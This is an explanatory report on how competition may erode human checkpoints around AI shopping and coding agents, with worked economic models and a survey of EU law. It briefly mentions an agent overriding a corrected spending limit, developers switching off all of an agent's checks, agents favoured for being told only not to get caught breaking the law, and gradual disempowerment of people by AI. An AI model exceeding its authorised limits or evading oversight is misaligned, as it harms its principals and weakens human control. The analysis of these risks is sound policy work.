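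Some exchanges have tried a smaller change, the speed bump, which briefly delays incoming orders. The American exchange IEX delays them by 350 millionths of a second. In 2015, the Canadian exchange TSX Alpha began delaying orders that accept an existing offer by a few milliseconds, which gave dealers time to withdraw outdated prices. *The Value of a Millisecond*, by Chen, Foley and colleagues, found that trading became more expensive across the Canadian market, but a 2018 Bank of Canada paper found no effect on market-wide costs. It is therefore unclear whether speed bumps help investors.

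### An answer in 50 milliseconds and an answer in 20 minutes

The economists' batches, each a tenth of a second long, make no difference to Leila. Suppose Priya's agent asks for a reconditioned washing machine, delivered this week. A rival shop's agent offers one for $320 after 50 milliseconds. Leila is mending a dryer and sees the request late, so she takes 20 minutes to offer a similar machine for $300. The rival has answered 24,000 times as fast, and 12,000 batches have passed before Leila replies.

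| | First come, first served | Hourly batch |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's offer arrives | After 0.05 seconds | After 0.05 seconds |
| Priya's agent decides | At once | When the batch closes |
| Leila's offer arrives | After the sale | Before the batch closes |
| Winner | The rival, at $320 | Leila, at $300 |

The batch gives the two offers equal standing, and Priya saves $20. But if batches close on the hour, a request that arrives at 2:50 closes at 3:00, and Leila still misses it. If requests arrive evenly through the hour, she can answer only two-thirds of them in time. The market could fix this by moving any request from the last half-hour into the next batch, so sellers always have at least 30 minutes to respond.

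Batching leaves other inequalities in place. If offers are public, the rival's agent can wait until the last second and bid $299, so the market should keep offers sealed until the close. The rival's agent can also answer every request in the city, while Leila, at five minutes per reply, can write at most 12 in an hour, with no time left for mending. A batch removes the penalty for being slow to answer, which helps sellers who already have something good to offer, but it doesn't give her the rival's sales data or bargaining skill.

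### A day to change one's mind

Reid and colleagues describe a company that authorises its agent to spend up to $20,000 on servers. While the agent is still negotiating, a manager realises the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new one. With a one-day clearance period and an invented price, events might run as follows:

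1. On Monday at 10 am, the two agents agree on $16,000. The supplier sets the servers aside but doesn't ship them.
2. The manager receives a summary with the price next to the current limit.
3. She can cancel until 10 am on Tuesday, and the supplier then puts the servers back on sale.
4. If she does nothing, the deal becomes final.

An order goes through if the principal doesn't respond, so the clearance period protects only principals who read their messages. The supplier also can't sell the servers to anyone else for that day. If cancelling is free, a buyer's agent could place the same order with 50 suppliers and then cancel 49 of the orders. A small cancellation fee or a rule that only a person can cancel would discourage this.

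Reid and colleagues also suggest a delay before an agent's decision takes effect, to slow feedback loops such as the one in the energy market. A fixed delay may not be enough. If 10,000 agents see the same price and each waits an hour, they will still switch together an hour later. Random delays would spread the switches out and give the supplier time to adjust.

### Payments that people can reverse

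People notice some mistakes only when the goods arrive. Whether they can still correct them depends partly on how they paid and on the law where they live.

| | Card dispute | European right of withdrawal | Stablecoin payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time allowed | Often around 120 days | 14 days after delivery, for most goods bought online | None, once the payment settles |
| Reason needed | Yes, such as goods that never came | None | Not applicable |
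| Who decides | The bank, then the card network | The buyer | The recipient, who may choose to send a refund |
| A typical gap | Goods that match the order | Goods made to order | Almost everything |

A card dispute may not help Priya with her size 9 running shoes, because the store delivered what her agent ordered. If she lived in the European Union, she could return them within 14 days despite the store's ban on returns, though she might have to pay the postage. For mistakes like hers, a right to return the goods is more useful than the ability to reverse a payment. The United States has no general federal right of this kind for online purchases.

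Final payment helps sellers. If payments can be reversed, a customer could collect a machine from Leila and then falsely tell the bank that it never arrived, leaving her without the machine or the money. Final payment suits both sides of a two-cent lookup, since examining a dispute would cost far more than the purchase.

Larger stablecoin purchases need a substitute for the card network. The buyer's wallet could pay into an account that releases the money after 14 days unless the buyer objects. Someone would still have to judge any objection, and Leila would have to wait two weeks for her income. A sensible rule would make payments final for small sums and for services that can't be returned, and reversible for goods that cost more than a household can easily lose.

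### How far the lessons of share trading carry over

Every share in a company is the same as every other, so an exchange can measure a fall in price and halt trading when it passes a threshold. Reconditioned washing machines differ in age, condition and warranty. If their average price drops 10% in an hour, sellers may be panicking, or a school may be selling off its old machines. Circuit breakers for such markets would have to rely more on counts of messages, orders and cancellations, which are easier to measure but are weaker evidence of a problem.

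The same variety complicates batches. An auction that sets one price for identical shares can't do the same for a cheap plumber who is free on Friday and an expensive one who is free today. The buyer's agent has to compare the offers, so its biases matter again. In a small town, an hourly batch might also contain only one offer, and a customer with a burst pipe can't wait longer for more.

Stock market regulators can also halt trading on every exchange at once. Nobody has that power over agents that buy through thousands of separate websites, so a circuit breaker on one site might only send them to a faster site.

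Ordinary commerce is in one respect easier to slow down than share trading. A share dealer who had to hold a price open for an hour could lose heavily if news arrived, so they would charge more or stop offering prices. Leila can safely hold a washing machine at $300 until the evening, and Priya doesn't need it before the weekend. A market in such goods could run at a pace people can follow most of the time, with a faster channel for emergencies and two-cent lookups.

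## How competition wears these safeguards down

An hourly batch gives Leila time to answer a shopper's agent. If a rival marketplace opens without batches and promises a deal within a second, shoppers in a hurry will go there, some sellers will follow, and the first marketplace will have to shorten its batches or lose business. Competition could weaken checkpoints and careful records in the same way, even if everyone involved thinks they are useful. The argument for expecting this has four premises.

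Safeguards take time and money. Anthropic concedes in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that nobody can start a large task and walk away when its coding agent asks before every change to a file. *Running auto mode in production* reports that some work at a customer company used to stall until somebody approved access to a folder. Anthropic was promoting a product that removes these delays, but its account of them is plausible.

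Unless a law or a payment network requires a safeguard, a firm's rivals can sell agents without it. No firm has to follow CHEQ, HEM or AESP, the three designs for requesting a person's approval.

Customers notice price and speed more than safety. Stripe's *AI shopping assistants* warns stores that agents compare prices in real time and will switch to a seller that consistently offers the same product for less, whatever the brand. A safeguard adds a little to the cost of every order, but shoppers rarely see the mistakes it prevents. The premise that customers notice safety less is the most doubtful one here, since many shoppers say they want to approve what agents buy.

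Stripe also warns that fraudsters can use agents to test stolen card details at scale. If one provider's weak checks make this easy, part of the harm falls on cardholders and banks that may never have dealt with that provider.

### A game between two firms

Suppose two companies, A and B, sell similar shopping agents, and both ask customers to approve large purchases. The table shows invented annual profits in millions of dollars.

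| | B keeps the checkpoint | B drops it |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the checkpoint** | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 4, B earns 14 |
| **A drops it** | A earns 14, B earns 4 | A earns 7, B earns 7 |

If only one of two rival firms drops the checkpoint, its agent is faster and it wins customers from the other. If both drop it, neither has a faster agent than its rival, and both pay more in refunds.

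If B keeps its checkpoint, A earns 14 by dropping its own and 10 by keeping it. If B drops its checkpoint, A earns 7 by dropping its own and 4 by keeping it. A therefore earns more by dropping its checkpoint whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both drop their checkpoints and earn 7, although each would earn 10 if both kept theirs. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise even when both firms are careful and think the checkpoint is useful.

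Now suppose that a firm expects to lose an amount L if it drops the checkpoint. L could be a fine, but it could also be compensation, disputed payments or lost reputation. If B keeps its checkpoint, dropping earns A 14 − L instead of 10, so it pays when L is below 4. If B drops its checkpoint, dropping earns A 7 − L instead of 4, so it pays when L is below 3. There are three possible outcomes:

- **L is below 3:** Both firms still drop the checkpoint. If L is 2, each earns 5, so the penalty has cost them money without saving the checkpoint.
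- **L is between 3 and 4:** One firm keeps the checkpoint and the other doesn't. If L is 3.5, the firm that drops it earns 10.5 and the firm that keeps it earns 4. The second firm has no reason to follow, because it would then earn 3.5.
- **L is above 4:** Both keep the checkpoint and earn 10.

In the middle range, each firm would rather be the one that drops the checkpoint, so the advantage may go to whichever moves first. If they choose at the same time, there is also an equilibrium in which each drops it with probability 4 − L, or half the time when L is 3.5. Some customers could then still find an agent that asks them, but they couldn't count on it.

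L is an expected loss, so a large penalty that firms rarely pay may have little effect. A fine of 20 with a 10% chance of detection gives an L of only 2, so both firms would still drop the checkpoint.

### When buyers can't tell which agents are safe

The game assumes that customers can see the difference between the two agents and mostly choose the faster one. Competition can also remove a safeguard that customers would pay for, if they can't tell which agents have it.

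Suppose a safe agent costs its provider $3 per task and is worth $5 to a customer. An unsafe one costs $1 and is worth $2, after allowing for occasional disasters. Customers who could tell them apart would pay up to $3 more for the safe agent, but those who can't will pay no more than the average value of the agents on offer.

If half the agents are safe, the average agent is worth $3.50. At that price, a safe agent earns its provider 50 cents and an unsafe one earns $2.50, so providers have a reason to switch to unsafe agents. Once fewer than a third of the agents are safe, the average falls below $3 and every safe agent loses money. Their providers leave, and customers are left with only unsafe agents, at $2 each.

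The economist George Akerlof described adverse selection in the market for used cars, and Tomašev and colleagues apply the idea to AI agents in *Distributional AGI Safety*. Safety checks use computing power and take time, so safer agents may lose out to less safe ones, which may start a "race to the bottom". They suggest certificates that let safe agents charge more, but concede that the costs and risks of complex tasks are hard to estimate in advance.

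Stores may have the same difficulty. TechRadar's *I'm a payments expert* describes purchases in which an agent enters the shopper's full card details in the checkout form. The store probably doesn't know that an agent is buying, so it can't offer better terms to more careful agents.

Adverse selection mostly threatens safeguards that users can't see. Ruth knows whether her agent asks before spending $540, but she can't tell how well it resists instructions hidden in a web page. Surveys in which people say they value safety therefore give some reason to expect that approval screens will survive competition, but very little reason to expect that hidden protections will.

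### From one market to the whole economy

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that similar pressures could take away people's influence over the economy, culture and government. They say these systems serve people fairly well because the systems depend on people. Companies need people to work and to spend their wages, and governments need people to pay taxes. People also steer these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company.

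When the paper appeared, consumer spending made up around 70% of American GDP and payments for labour around 60%. The labour share had been remarkably stable for over a century. If AI replaces most labour, money will no longer flow mainly to workers, and companies will have less reason to produce what people want. People will also find it harder to steer the economy deliberately, since a strike achieves little when the employer can run more software instead.

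Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies that keep strict human oversight "would likely find themselves at a significant competitive disadvantage", and that those that give AI systems more control would replace them. They add that firms can spend their profits on influencing politics and culture, which makes protective laws less likely. Firms and workers may also stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over. For example, a marketplace that plans to dismiss its reviewers in two years has little reason to train them now, and their poor work may then seem to justify dismissing them.

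The paper distinguishes two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people remain well off but make a shrinking share of economic decisions. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and materials. This could plausibly end in human extinction, and the researchers know of no concrete, plausible plan to prevent it.

For agent markets, the most useful part of this argument is the link between people's roles. If Tom loses his work to software, he also has less to spend as a buyer and less influence over the rules. The larger conclusion also assumes that governments won't step in while they still can, though they sometimes do. After the 2010 flash crash, American regulators imposed trading halts on every exchange, so none could gain by leaving them out. Regulators would find it harder to step in if people depended on agents for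 most of their income.

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that safeguards could disappear without anybody deciding to remove them. The biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later generations resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI agents can meet all three, because companies build different agents, base new ones on old ones, and copy whatever sells.

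Suppose 80% of the shopping agents in use ask before they buy, and those that don't ask gain users 10% faster each quarter. After 15 quarters, just under half of the agents in use would ask, even if no company had changed its own product.

In a fictional story by Hendrycks, companies check their AI systems' work carefully at first, then remove the checks to save money after months or years in which nobody has to correct anything. Agents with weaker constraints also do better, since an agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told not to break it.

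Selection favors whichever agents buyers reward. If a wave of fraud made people abandon agents that act without asking for approval, competition would spread the ones that ask. Hendrycks's historical evidence is that AI became less transparent as it improved. People could inspect the explicit rules of Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, but AlphaZero, which taught itself to play far better, is much harder to explain. This shows that developers will give up transparency for a large gain in ability. Removing an approval screen saves time but doesn't make an agent more capable, so the chess example is weak evidence about checkpoints.

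### When checking becomes the main cost

The pressure to drop checkpoints may grow as agents improve. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, compare the cost of automating a task with the cost of verifying the result. Computing power and accumulated knowledge keep lowering the cost of automation, while human time limits how far the cost of verification can fall. Human verification then becomes the scarce input, and growth in useful output depends on how much of it is available.

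Suppose an agent's work on an order costs $5 and a person's check costs $2. A firm that skips the check cuts its costs by 29%. If the cost of the agent's work later falls to five cents, skipping the same check cuts costs by 98%. A firm that keeps the check then finds it much harder to match the price of a rival that skips it.

Catalini and colleagues divide work into four zones. The examples here are new.

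| | People can afford to check it | People can't afford to check it |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone: an agent reorders printer paper | Runaway risk zone: agents negotiate thousands of linked supply contracts |
| **Hard to automate** | Human artisan zone: Tom fits a washing machine | Pure tacit zone: an investor judges whether an unusual business will succeed |

In the runaway risk zone, it becomes "privately rational" for a firm to use unchecked agents, because the firm keeps the gains while the rest of the economy bears much of the risk. Measured output rises, but some of it only appears to meet people's needs.

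The researchers also expect the supply of capable checkers to shrink. Junior employees become experts partly by doing routine work, so automating that work removes some of their training. Experts also help train their AI replacements by turning what they know into data. The paper cites a study that found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. This is consistent with the researchers' account, but it will take years to see whether it leads to fewer experts.

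Household shopping is less vulnerable than this account might suggest. According to the paper, early AI products spread where people could check the output in seconds, and Ruth can judge the price of a washing machine without expertise. The shortage is more serious for a wholesaler's contracts or the few analysts who oversee a whole market.

The paper also warns against using AI to check AI, since both systems may have the same blind spots. But the automatic check in Anthropic's experiment caught many more dangerous commands than people did.

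### What firms have removed so far

The clearest case of a company removing a checkpoint is in programming. When Claude Code still asked for approval by default, some developers turned off all the checks, using an option that Anthropic warns can lead to destructive results. Anthropic then offered auto mode, which relies on an automatic check instead of the developer's approval. According to Hightower (2026), auto mode became the default for new sessions on three subscription plans on 14 August 2026. Hightower argues that most teams didn't adapt their other controls when responsibility for safety moved from the developer to the software.

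Claude Code goes back to asking a person for approval if the software blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. At the customer company, about 10% of one team's sessions since mid-May included at least one blocked action, though this figure doesn't measure how often the software was right.

Some shopping products replace confirmation at the time of purchase with a condition the shopper sets in advance. *How to set up Amazon Alexa's price drop alerts and auto-buy feature* (Godwin, 2026) explains how customers can have Amazon buy an item automatically when the price drops. A customer who has chosen both the product and the price gives up little by not being asked again, unless the delivery date or returns policy has changed in the meantime.

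OpenAI already expects to relax an approval requirement it has only just introduced. ChatGPT Wallet requires a fingerprint, a face scan or a similar check for every purchase. In *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, Steele (2026) quotes the company as expecting users eventually to "delegate purchases entirely to their agent". Users would set spending limits, categories or time periods, and approve in advance any purchases within them. OpenAI says it would add stronger safeguards, including clear records of authorisation.

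Shopify, which provides software for online stores, is a counterexample because it has opened its checkout to agents while keeping a human checkpoint. Southern (2026) reports in *Shopify Extends WebMCP Into Checkout For Browser Agents* that agents in a shopper's browser can now update the checkout but can place the order only after the buyer confirms it.

There is much less evidence that trade is moving to markets with fewer checks. *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents* (Goswami, 2026) contrasts Amazon, which banned Muse, with Shopify, which welcomed it. Steele reports that United Airlines has announced limits on agents, including those that reach it through travel agencies. Whether a company admits agents is a separate matter from how carefully anyone checks what they do. Bishop reports that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency for its block, so an agent that goes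 elsewhere may be avoiding a check, a commercial barrier or both.

The closest example of such a move is the shift from commerce protocols to stores' own pages, which Forter recorded in autumn 2026. A store may learn less about an agent that fills in a form like a person than about one that uses a commerce protocol. But Muse's popularity explains much of the shift, and nothing suggests that shoppers chose Muse to avoid checks.

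### Needless safeguards and costly ones

A firm may remove a safeguard because it didn't work or because keeping it lost the firm sales. People lose nothing in the first case. A good test of the motive is whether the firm would still have removed the safeguard if all its rivals had to keep it.

Claude Code probably passes, because the automatic check's results gave Anthropic a reason to change the default even without competition. Independent tests of the replacement would help, since Anthropic both benefits from the change and produced the evidence for it.

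OpenAI can't yet have comparable evidence for its plan, because ChatGPT Wallet is so new. Its decision to drop the checkpoint will be easier to defend if it first learns how often users reject a purchase and what those rejections prevent. If it instead drops the checkpoint soon after a rival does, competition will be the more likely reason.

A long run without mistakes is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Suppose an agent makes one disastrous purchase in every 10,000, on average. About 90% of firms that used it for 1,000 purchases would see no disasters. With 95% confidence, a clean record of that length rules out only disaster rates above about three in 1,000. The companies in Hendrycks's story make this error when they treat the absence of corrections as proof that nobody needs to check.

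These cases show that checkpoints are a burden, that firms want to reduce that burden, and that limits set in advance are a popular replacement. None of them shows a firm dropping a safeguard because a rival had, even though it believed the safeguard was useful. The evidence fits the two-firm game, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that companies are learning which questions are worth asking.

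### Why firms might keep safeguards anyway

A provider can lose money by dropping a checkpoint, even if it isn't fined. Suppose a provider handles 10,000 orders a month and earns $5 on each. An approval screen makes 3% of shoppers give up, which costs it $1,500 a month. Without the screen, 100 more orders go wrong each month, and each costs $40 in refunds, postage and staff time. Dropping the screen would therefore bring in $1,500 a month but cost $4,000.

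If the provider bears only $10 of each loss, however, and shoppers or stores bear the rest, dropping the checkpoint costs it $1,000 and saves it $1,500. In this example, the provider has a financial reason to keep the checkpoint only if it bears more than $15 per bad order. The rules on who pays for an agent's mistakes are still unsettled, and they may therefore matter more to whether checkpoints last than any rule that directly governs them.

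Many buyers are also cautious. Montonio's *Agentic ecommerce* cites an Accenture finding that 82% of bank customers want to approve every action an automated agent takes. People may be less careful in practice than surveys suggest, since Claude Code's users approved almost every request. Still, a company that ignored this preference would risk losing customers before they tried its agent.

Some companies use safeguards to attract customers. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) advertises the security check on every purchase as part of "a new bar for secure payments by agents". Steele notes that customers have heard many stories about AI making things up, and have also heard OpenAI admit that its models had breached other systems' security. That history gives OpenAI a good reason to appear careful, at least until customers become less worried.

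Firms that compete for years may also restrain each other. In the two-firm game, A gains 4 in the first year if it drops the checkpoint. If B responds by dropping its own for good, A earns 7 instead of 10 in every later year. With a discount factor of 0.9, those losses are worth

3 × 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 27

today, far more than the gain. Keeping the checkpoint can pay whenever the discount factor is at least 4/7, or about 0.57. But each firm has to notice when the other drops its checkpoint, and expect to remain in business long enough for the response to matter. This restraint is weaker in a crowded market, where a new company can win customers before anyone responds, and it doesn't protect safeguards that rivals can't see.

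Verification may also get cheaper. Catalini and colleagues recommend tools that condense an agent's behaviour so that experts can assess it quickly. They also want agents to become more cautious when nobody can check them. A company that can verify results reliably could then sell guaranteed outcomes. For example, a provider that promised to refund every wrong purchase its agent made would have its own reason to keep good checks.

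Less frequent approval also doesn't always mean less control. PYMNTS's *Autonomous Agents Challenge Retailers to Earn Trust* argues that people stay in control if they can set boundaries, pause an agent and reverse its decisions. That is reasonable for principals in ordinary shopping, but limits set in advance still miss problems nobody foresaw, such as Leila's dangerous pumps. The argument also doesn't cover people on the other side of the deal, such as Tom, who can't set boundaries for the agent that decides whether to hire him.

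### Which safeguards are most exposed

A safeguard is more likely to survive if it costs little, customers can see it, and the firm that pays for it also benefits. It is even more likely to survive if no single firm can remove it. These ratings are judgements based on the evidence above, not measurements.

| Safeguard | Who mainly bears the cost | Who mainly benefits | Exposure to competition |
|---|---|---|---|
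| Time for people to answer offers | Shoppers and marketplaces | Small sellers and hired workers | High |
| Approval of small, routine purchases | Shoppers | Shoppers | High |
| Readable messages between one company's agents | The company | Outside overseers | High |
| Human review of flagged cases | Marketplaces | Everyone in the market | High as volumes grow |
| Approval of large or irreversible purchases | Shoppers | Shoppers, and providers that pay for mistakes | Moderate |
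| A website where people can buy directly | Stores | Direct buyers, and stores that sell advertising | Low at Amazon, higher elsewhere |
| Spending limits | Almost nobody | Shoppers and providers | Low |
| Signed payment records | Stores and payment companies | The same companies, in disputes | Low |
| Trading halts that cover every exchange | All traders | Everyone in the market | Low while regulators require them |

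Routine approvals will probably disappear first. Retail Technology describes a survey in which nearly half of shoppers would let an agent make "boring" purchases, with household items the most popular choice. Losing these approvals would be a modest loss if spending limits and easy returns remained. Ruth's approval of a $540 washing machine is more likely to last, because answering one question takes her little time and a mistake would cost her a lot.

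Spending limits are easier to keep, since software applies them at almost no cost and they protect the agent's provider as well as its customers. They can still become too loose to be useful, because a provider that wants more sales has a reason to suggest high limits. Signed records are likely to remain in use because stores and payment companies need evidence when a customer disputes a charge.

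The most vulnerable safeguards protect people who aren't the agent's customers. Priya may save $20 if her agent waits an hour for Leila's offer, but on most purchases she would gain little from waiting and notice only the delay. Her agent's provider gains even less. Tom's right to an explanation of his ranking costs the scheduling company money and brings it no extra orders. Competition could therefore leave Ruth and Priya fairly well protected as principals while removing the arrangements that let Leila sell and Tom find work.

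## Rules and incentives that could keep the safeguards in place

A scheduling company that stops explaining its rankings to plumbers saves money and loses no customers. Rules and incentives can discourage this by making explanations cheaper to provide, making it costly to drop them, or keeping companies that don't provide them out of the market.

| Remedy | What it mainly changes | Who would enforce it | How a breach would come to light |
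|---|---|---|---|
| Certificates | The cost of a safeguard, which a higher price offsets | Licensed auditors | Repeat tests of live agents |
| Open technical standards | The cost of a safeguard | Stores and payment companies that reject incompatible messages | Compatibility tests |
| Insurance priced by risk | The penalty for dropping a safeguard | Insurers | Claims and checks of logs |
| Legal duties of oversight | The penalty for dropping a safeguard | Regulators and courts | Complaints and inspections |
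| Payment-network conditions | Entry to the market | Card networks, through banks | Disputed payments |
| Compulsory registration | Entry to the market | A regulator, through payment companies | Payments from unregistered agents |

### Certificates that earn a higher price

The safety certificates that Tomašev and colleagues propose could counter adverse selection. In the earlier example, a safe agent cost $3 per task and was worth $5, while an unsafe one cost $1 and was worth $2. If customers trust the certificate and testing adds 50 cents to the cost of each task, a certified safe agent sells for $5 and earns $1.50 per task. That is more than the $1 earned by an uncertified unsafe agent, which sells for $2.

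Easy tests would give providers a reason to enter unsafe agents instead of safe ones. An unsafe agent earns $3.50 if it passes and 50 cents if it fails. Once unsafe agents pass more than a third of the time, providers earn more on average from an unsafe agent than from a safe one.

A provider could also submit a careful model for testing and then run a cheaper one. Tomašev and colleagues recommend regular recertification and continued attacks on live agents by specialist testers. Providers would find it especially hard to prepare for testers who pose as ordinary customers.

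The certifiers need supervision too. The researchers favour "regulatory markets", in which licensed private firms compete to check agents against public safety goals. But providers who choose their own certifiers will probably choose lenient ones. A regulator could assign certifiers at random and withdraw the licence of any whose approved agents keep failing.

Even an accurate certificate mostly protects the safeguards that customers will pay for. Ruth might pay extra for an agent that resists fraud, but few shoppers would do so for one that tells plumbers how it ranks them.

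### Insurance priced by risk

Suppose a small company with $50,000 in assets runs agents that have a 1% chance each year of causing $1 million of harm. The expected harm is $10,000 a year, but the company can't lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss is only $500. A safeguard that costs $2,000 a year and halves the risk would save the company $250 a year, so the company has no financial reason to buy it.

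Now suppose the law requires full insurance, and the premium equals the expected claims. The company buys the same safeguard because it cuts the premium from $10,000 to $5,000. Tomašev and colleagues would also let insurers refuse cover to agents with poor controls, which would keep those agents out of the market.

Insurers can check logs, but a company might switch a safeguard off between checks. If the insurer then refuses a claim, the victim loses the payout. A better rule would make the insurer pay the victim first and then recover the money from the company.

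Insurers will find the risk difficult to price at first. Agents have bought goods in any volume for only a few months, so there are few past claims to learn from. Thousands of agents running on the same model could also fail in the same week, and an insurer that had treated them as separate risks might not have enough money to pay the claims.

Insurance covers only losses that the law makes a company pay for. If Priya has to bear the cost of her size 9 shoes, her agent's provider pays the same premium however poor its approval screen is. Insurance can therefore strengthen liability rules but can't replace them.

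### Who controls the protocols

Several of the main protocols have moved from the companies that wrote them to industry bodies, though large companies still have a lot of influence there. The last column lists possible requirements, not current rules.

| Protocol or standard | Who controls it | What they could require |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) | The FIDO Alliance, whose payments group has chairs from Mastercard and Visa | Mandates that cover sizes and returns |
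| Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent | Projects under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit organisation, after transfers from Anthropic and Google | Proof of authority whenever one agent passes work to another |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | OpenAI and Stripe, which developed it together | A person's approval before a large order |
| Chip-card standards | EMVCo, which six card networks own | A record of what the shopper authorised |

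A standards body can make a safeguard easier to adopt, but it can't make anyone use it. If AP2 had a standard condition for returns, stores' software would recognise it, and Priya could insist on returnable shoes without having her order rejected. A fast, common approval screen would also give firms less reason to drop checkpoints. In the two-firm game, a firm that drops its checkpoint while its rival keeps one earns 14 instead of 10. If the common screen reduced that 14 to 11, the expected penalty needed to deter the firm would fall from just over 4 to just over 1.

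Governments can help write such standards. PYMNTS's *Why It's Time to Know Your Agent* (2026) reports that NIST, the American standards agency, started an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February. NIST's standards are usually voluntary, so they would mainly lower costs. Anyone can also copy an open protocol, delete a check from it, and use the altered version unless stores or payment companies refuse it.

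Card networks have more power, because a store that breaks their rules may lose the ability to take cards. They can also change who pays for a disputed purchase, as they did to promote chip cards. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* lists Visa's Agentic Ready programme, whose first phase began in Britain and Europe in March 2026. A network sees payments and disputes, so it could notice that one provider's agents cause unusually many complaints. But an agent can avoid the network's conditions by typing in card details as a person would, or by paying in stablecoins.

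The card networks' interests only partly match shoppers' interests. The networks earn fees when people buy, and fraud drives people away from cards, so they have good reason to require proof of who an agent is and what its principal authorised. They have much less reason to require a pause in which Ruth might decide not to buy, or an hour in which Leila can make an offer. They would also gain from agent credentials that work only with cards.

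Large platforms have a similar conflict. They can set terms for the agents they admit, and Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* notes that some have adjusted their handling of fraud and disputed payments. Amazon could demand strict safeguards from outside agents and be right about the risks, but it would also be protecting its own agents from competition. A law could let platforms set safety conditions as long as their own agents meet the same ones.

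### Compulsory registration

Tomašev and colleagues propose a compulsory registry that ties each agent to an owner. Unregistered agents could not trade, and any agent that a registered agent helped to create would also have to register.

The PYMNTS article describes a similar idea called Know Your Agent, which is modelled on the checks banks make on their customers and would also monitor agents' behaviour. The proposal comes from Johnny Ayers, whose company sells identity checks.

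Payment companies could enforce registration at little cost by rejecting payments from agents that aren't on the register. But they would have trouble spotting an agent that enters its principal's card details on a store's web page, which is how most agents on Forter's network bought things in late November. A fraudster could also register an agent in the name of somebody with no money.

Registration identifies who is responsible, but it doesn't show that the agent is safe. It becomes much more powerful if dropping a required safeguard can cost a firm its registration. In the two-firm game, a firm that expects to earn $10 million a year, with a discount factor of 0.9, has future profits worth

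10 × 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = $90 million.

Even a 5% chance of losing them is an expected loss of $4.5 million, enough to make both firms keep the checkpoint. But a regulator might hesitate to shut out a firm with millions of customers, and firms would know this. A threat to suspend only new sign-ups would be smaller and more believable.

### What the law says about human oversight

The EU's AI Act contains the most detailed oversight duties. Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, notice faults, guard against relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article generally requires a person to approve each decision.

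National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the areas the high-risk rules cover. An agent that buys washing machines would normally fall outside them, so the Act doesn't entitle Ruth to a checkpoint. But the employment category includes access to self-employment and systems that assign tasks based on people's behaviour or personal traits. If Tom worked in the EU, the Act could cover the agent that ranks him.

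These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in the listed areas, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products such as machinery, according to Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies. Once the duties apply, national authorities will be able to fine large companies up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

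The Act's transparency rules became enforceable on 2 August 2026, as PYMNTS's *EU AI Act Transparency Rules Put Financial Institutions on Compliance Front Line* (2026) reports. Under these rules, an AI system that deals directly with people must generally tell them it is an AI, unless this is obvious. Tom would therefore learn that an AI agent had offered him a job, but he would not learn why it had rejected him for the previous one.

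Data-protection law may help him more. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law allows them. In the first two cases, the person can ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Britain has loosened the restriction but kept similar safeguards. The law firm Freshfields (2026) concludes that companies must build systems that let people meaningfully challenge agents' decisions.

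A company might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the software proposes, but courts can reject this. In 2023, an Amsterdam appeal court found that human involvement was little more than symbolic when Uber removed drivers from its app for alleged fraud. But a court can only rule if somebody brings a case, and an individual plumber may not know that software made the decision.

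The EU's Platform Work Directive goes further for people who get work through digital platforms, including the self-employed. Only a person may decide to suspend or close a worker's account. Workers can ask the platform to explain and review important decisions, and it must answer review requests within two weeks. Platforms must evaluate their automated systems at least every two years and involve workers' representatives. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put these rules into national law. The directive would probably cover a scheduling company that organises plumbers' work through an app, but perhaps not a retailer that occasionally hires a plumber.

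### Rules on agent payments in 2026

The EU has no special rules for payments by agents, as the law firm Osborne Clarke notes, so its general payment law applies. When a customer starts an electronic payment, the payment company must usually apply strong customer authentication, which means checking at least two separate proofs of identity, such as possession of a phone and a fingerprint. For online payments, the approval normally has to be tied to a specific amount and payee. That fits badly with an open mandate, which lets an agent choose the amount and payee within limits. Some small or low-risk payments are exempt.

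A new EU Payment Services Regulation would keep strong authentication. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the member states approved their version by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October 2026. The European Parliament still has to vote on it. According to PwC Legal, the law would apply 21 months after it enters into force, so companies would have until late 2028 even if it enters into force early in 2027.

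Berryman (2026) argues in *An agent's purchase is not an MIT* that when an agent buys something the customer asked for, the new text bars providers from skipping authentication by treating the purchase as "merchant-initiated", like a subscription renewal. A customer could still give a standing mandate directly to a store, which could then take later payments without authentication. If this reading is right, the law would preserve a checkpoint that competition might otherwise remove. It could also steer agents towards a few large stores, because Ruth is unlikely to set up a mandate with a repair shop she may use once.

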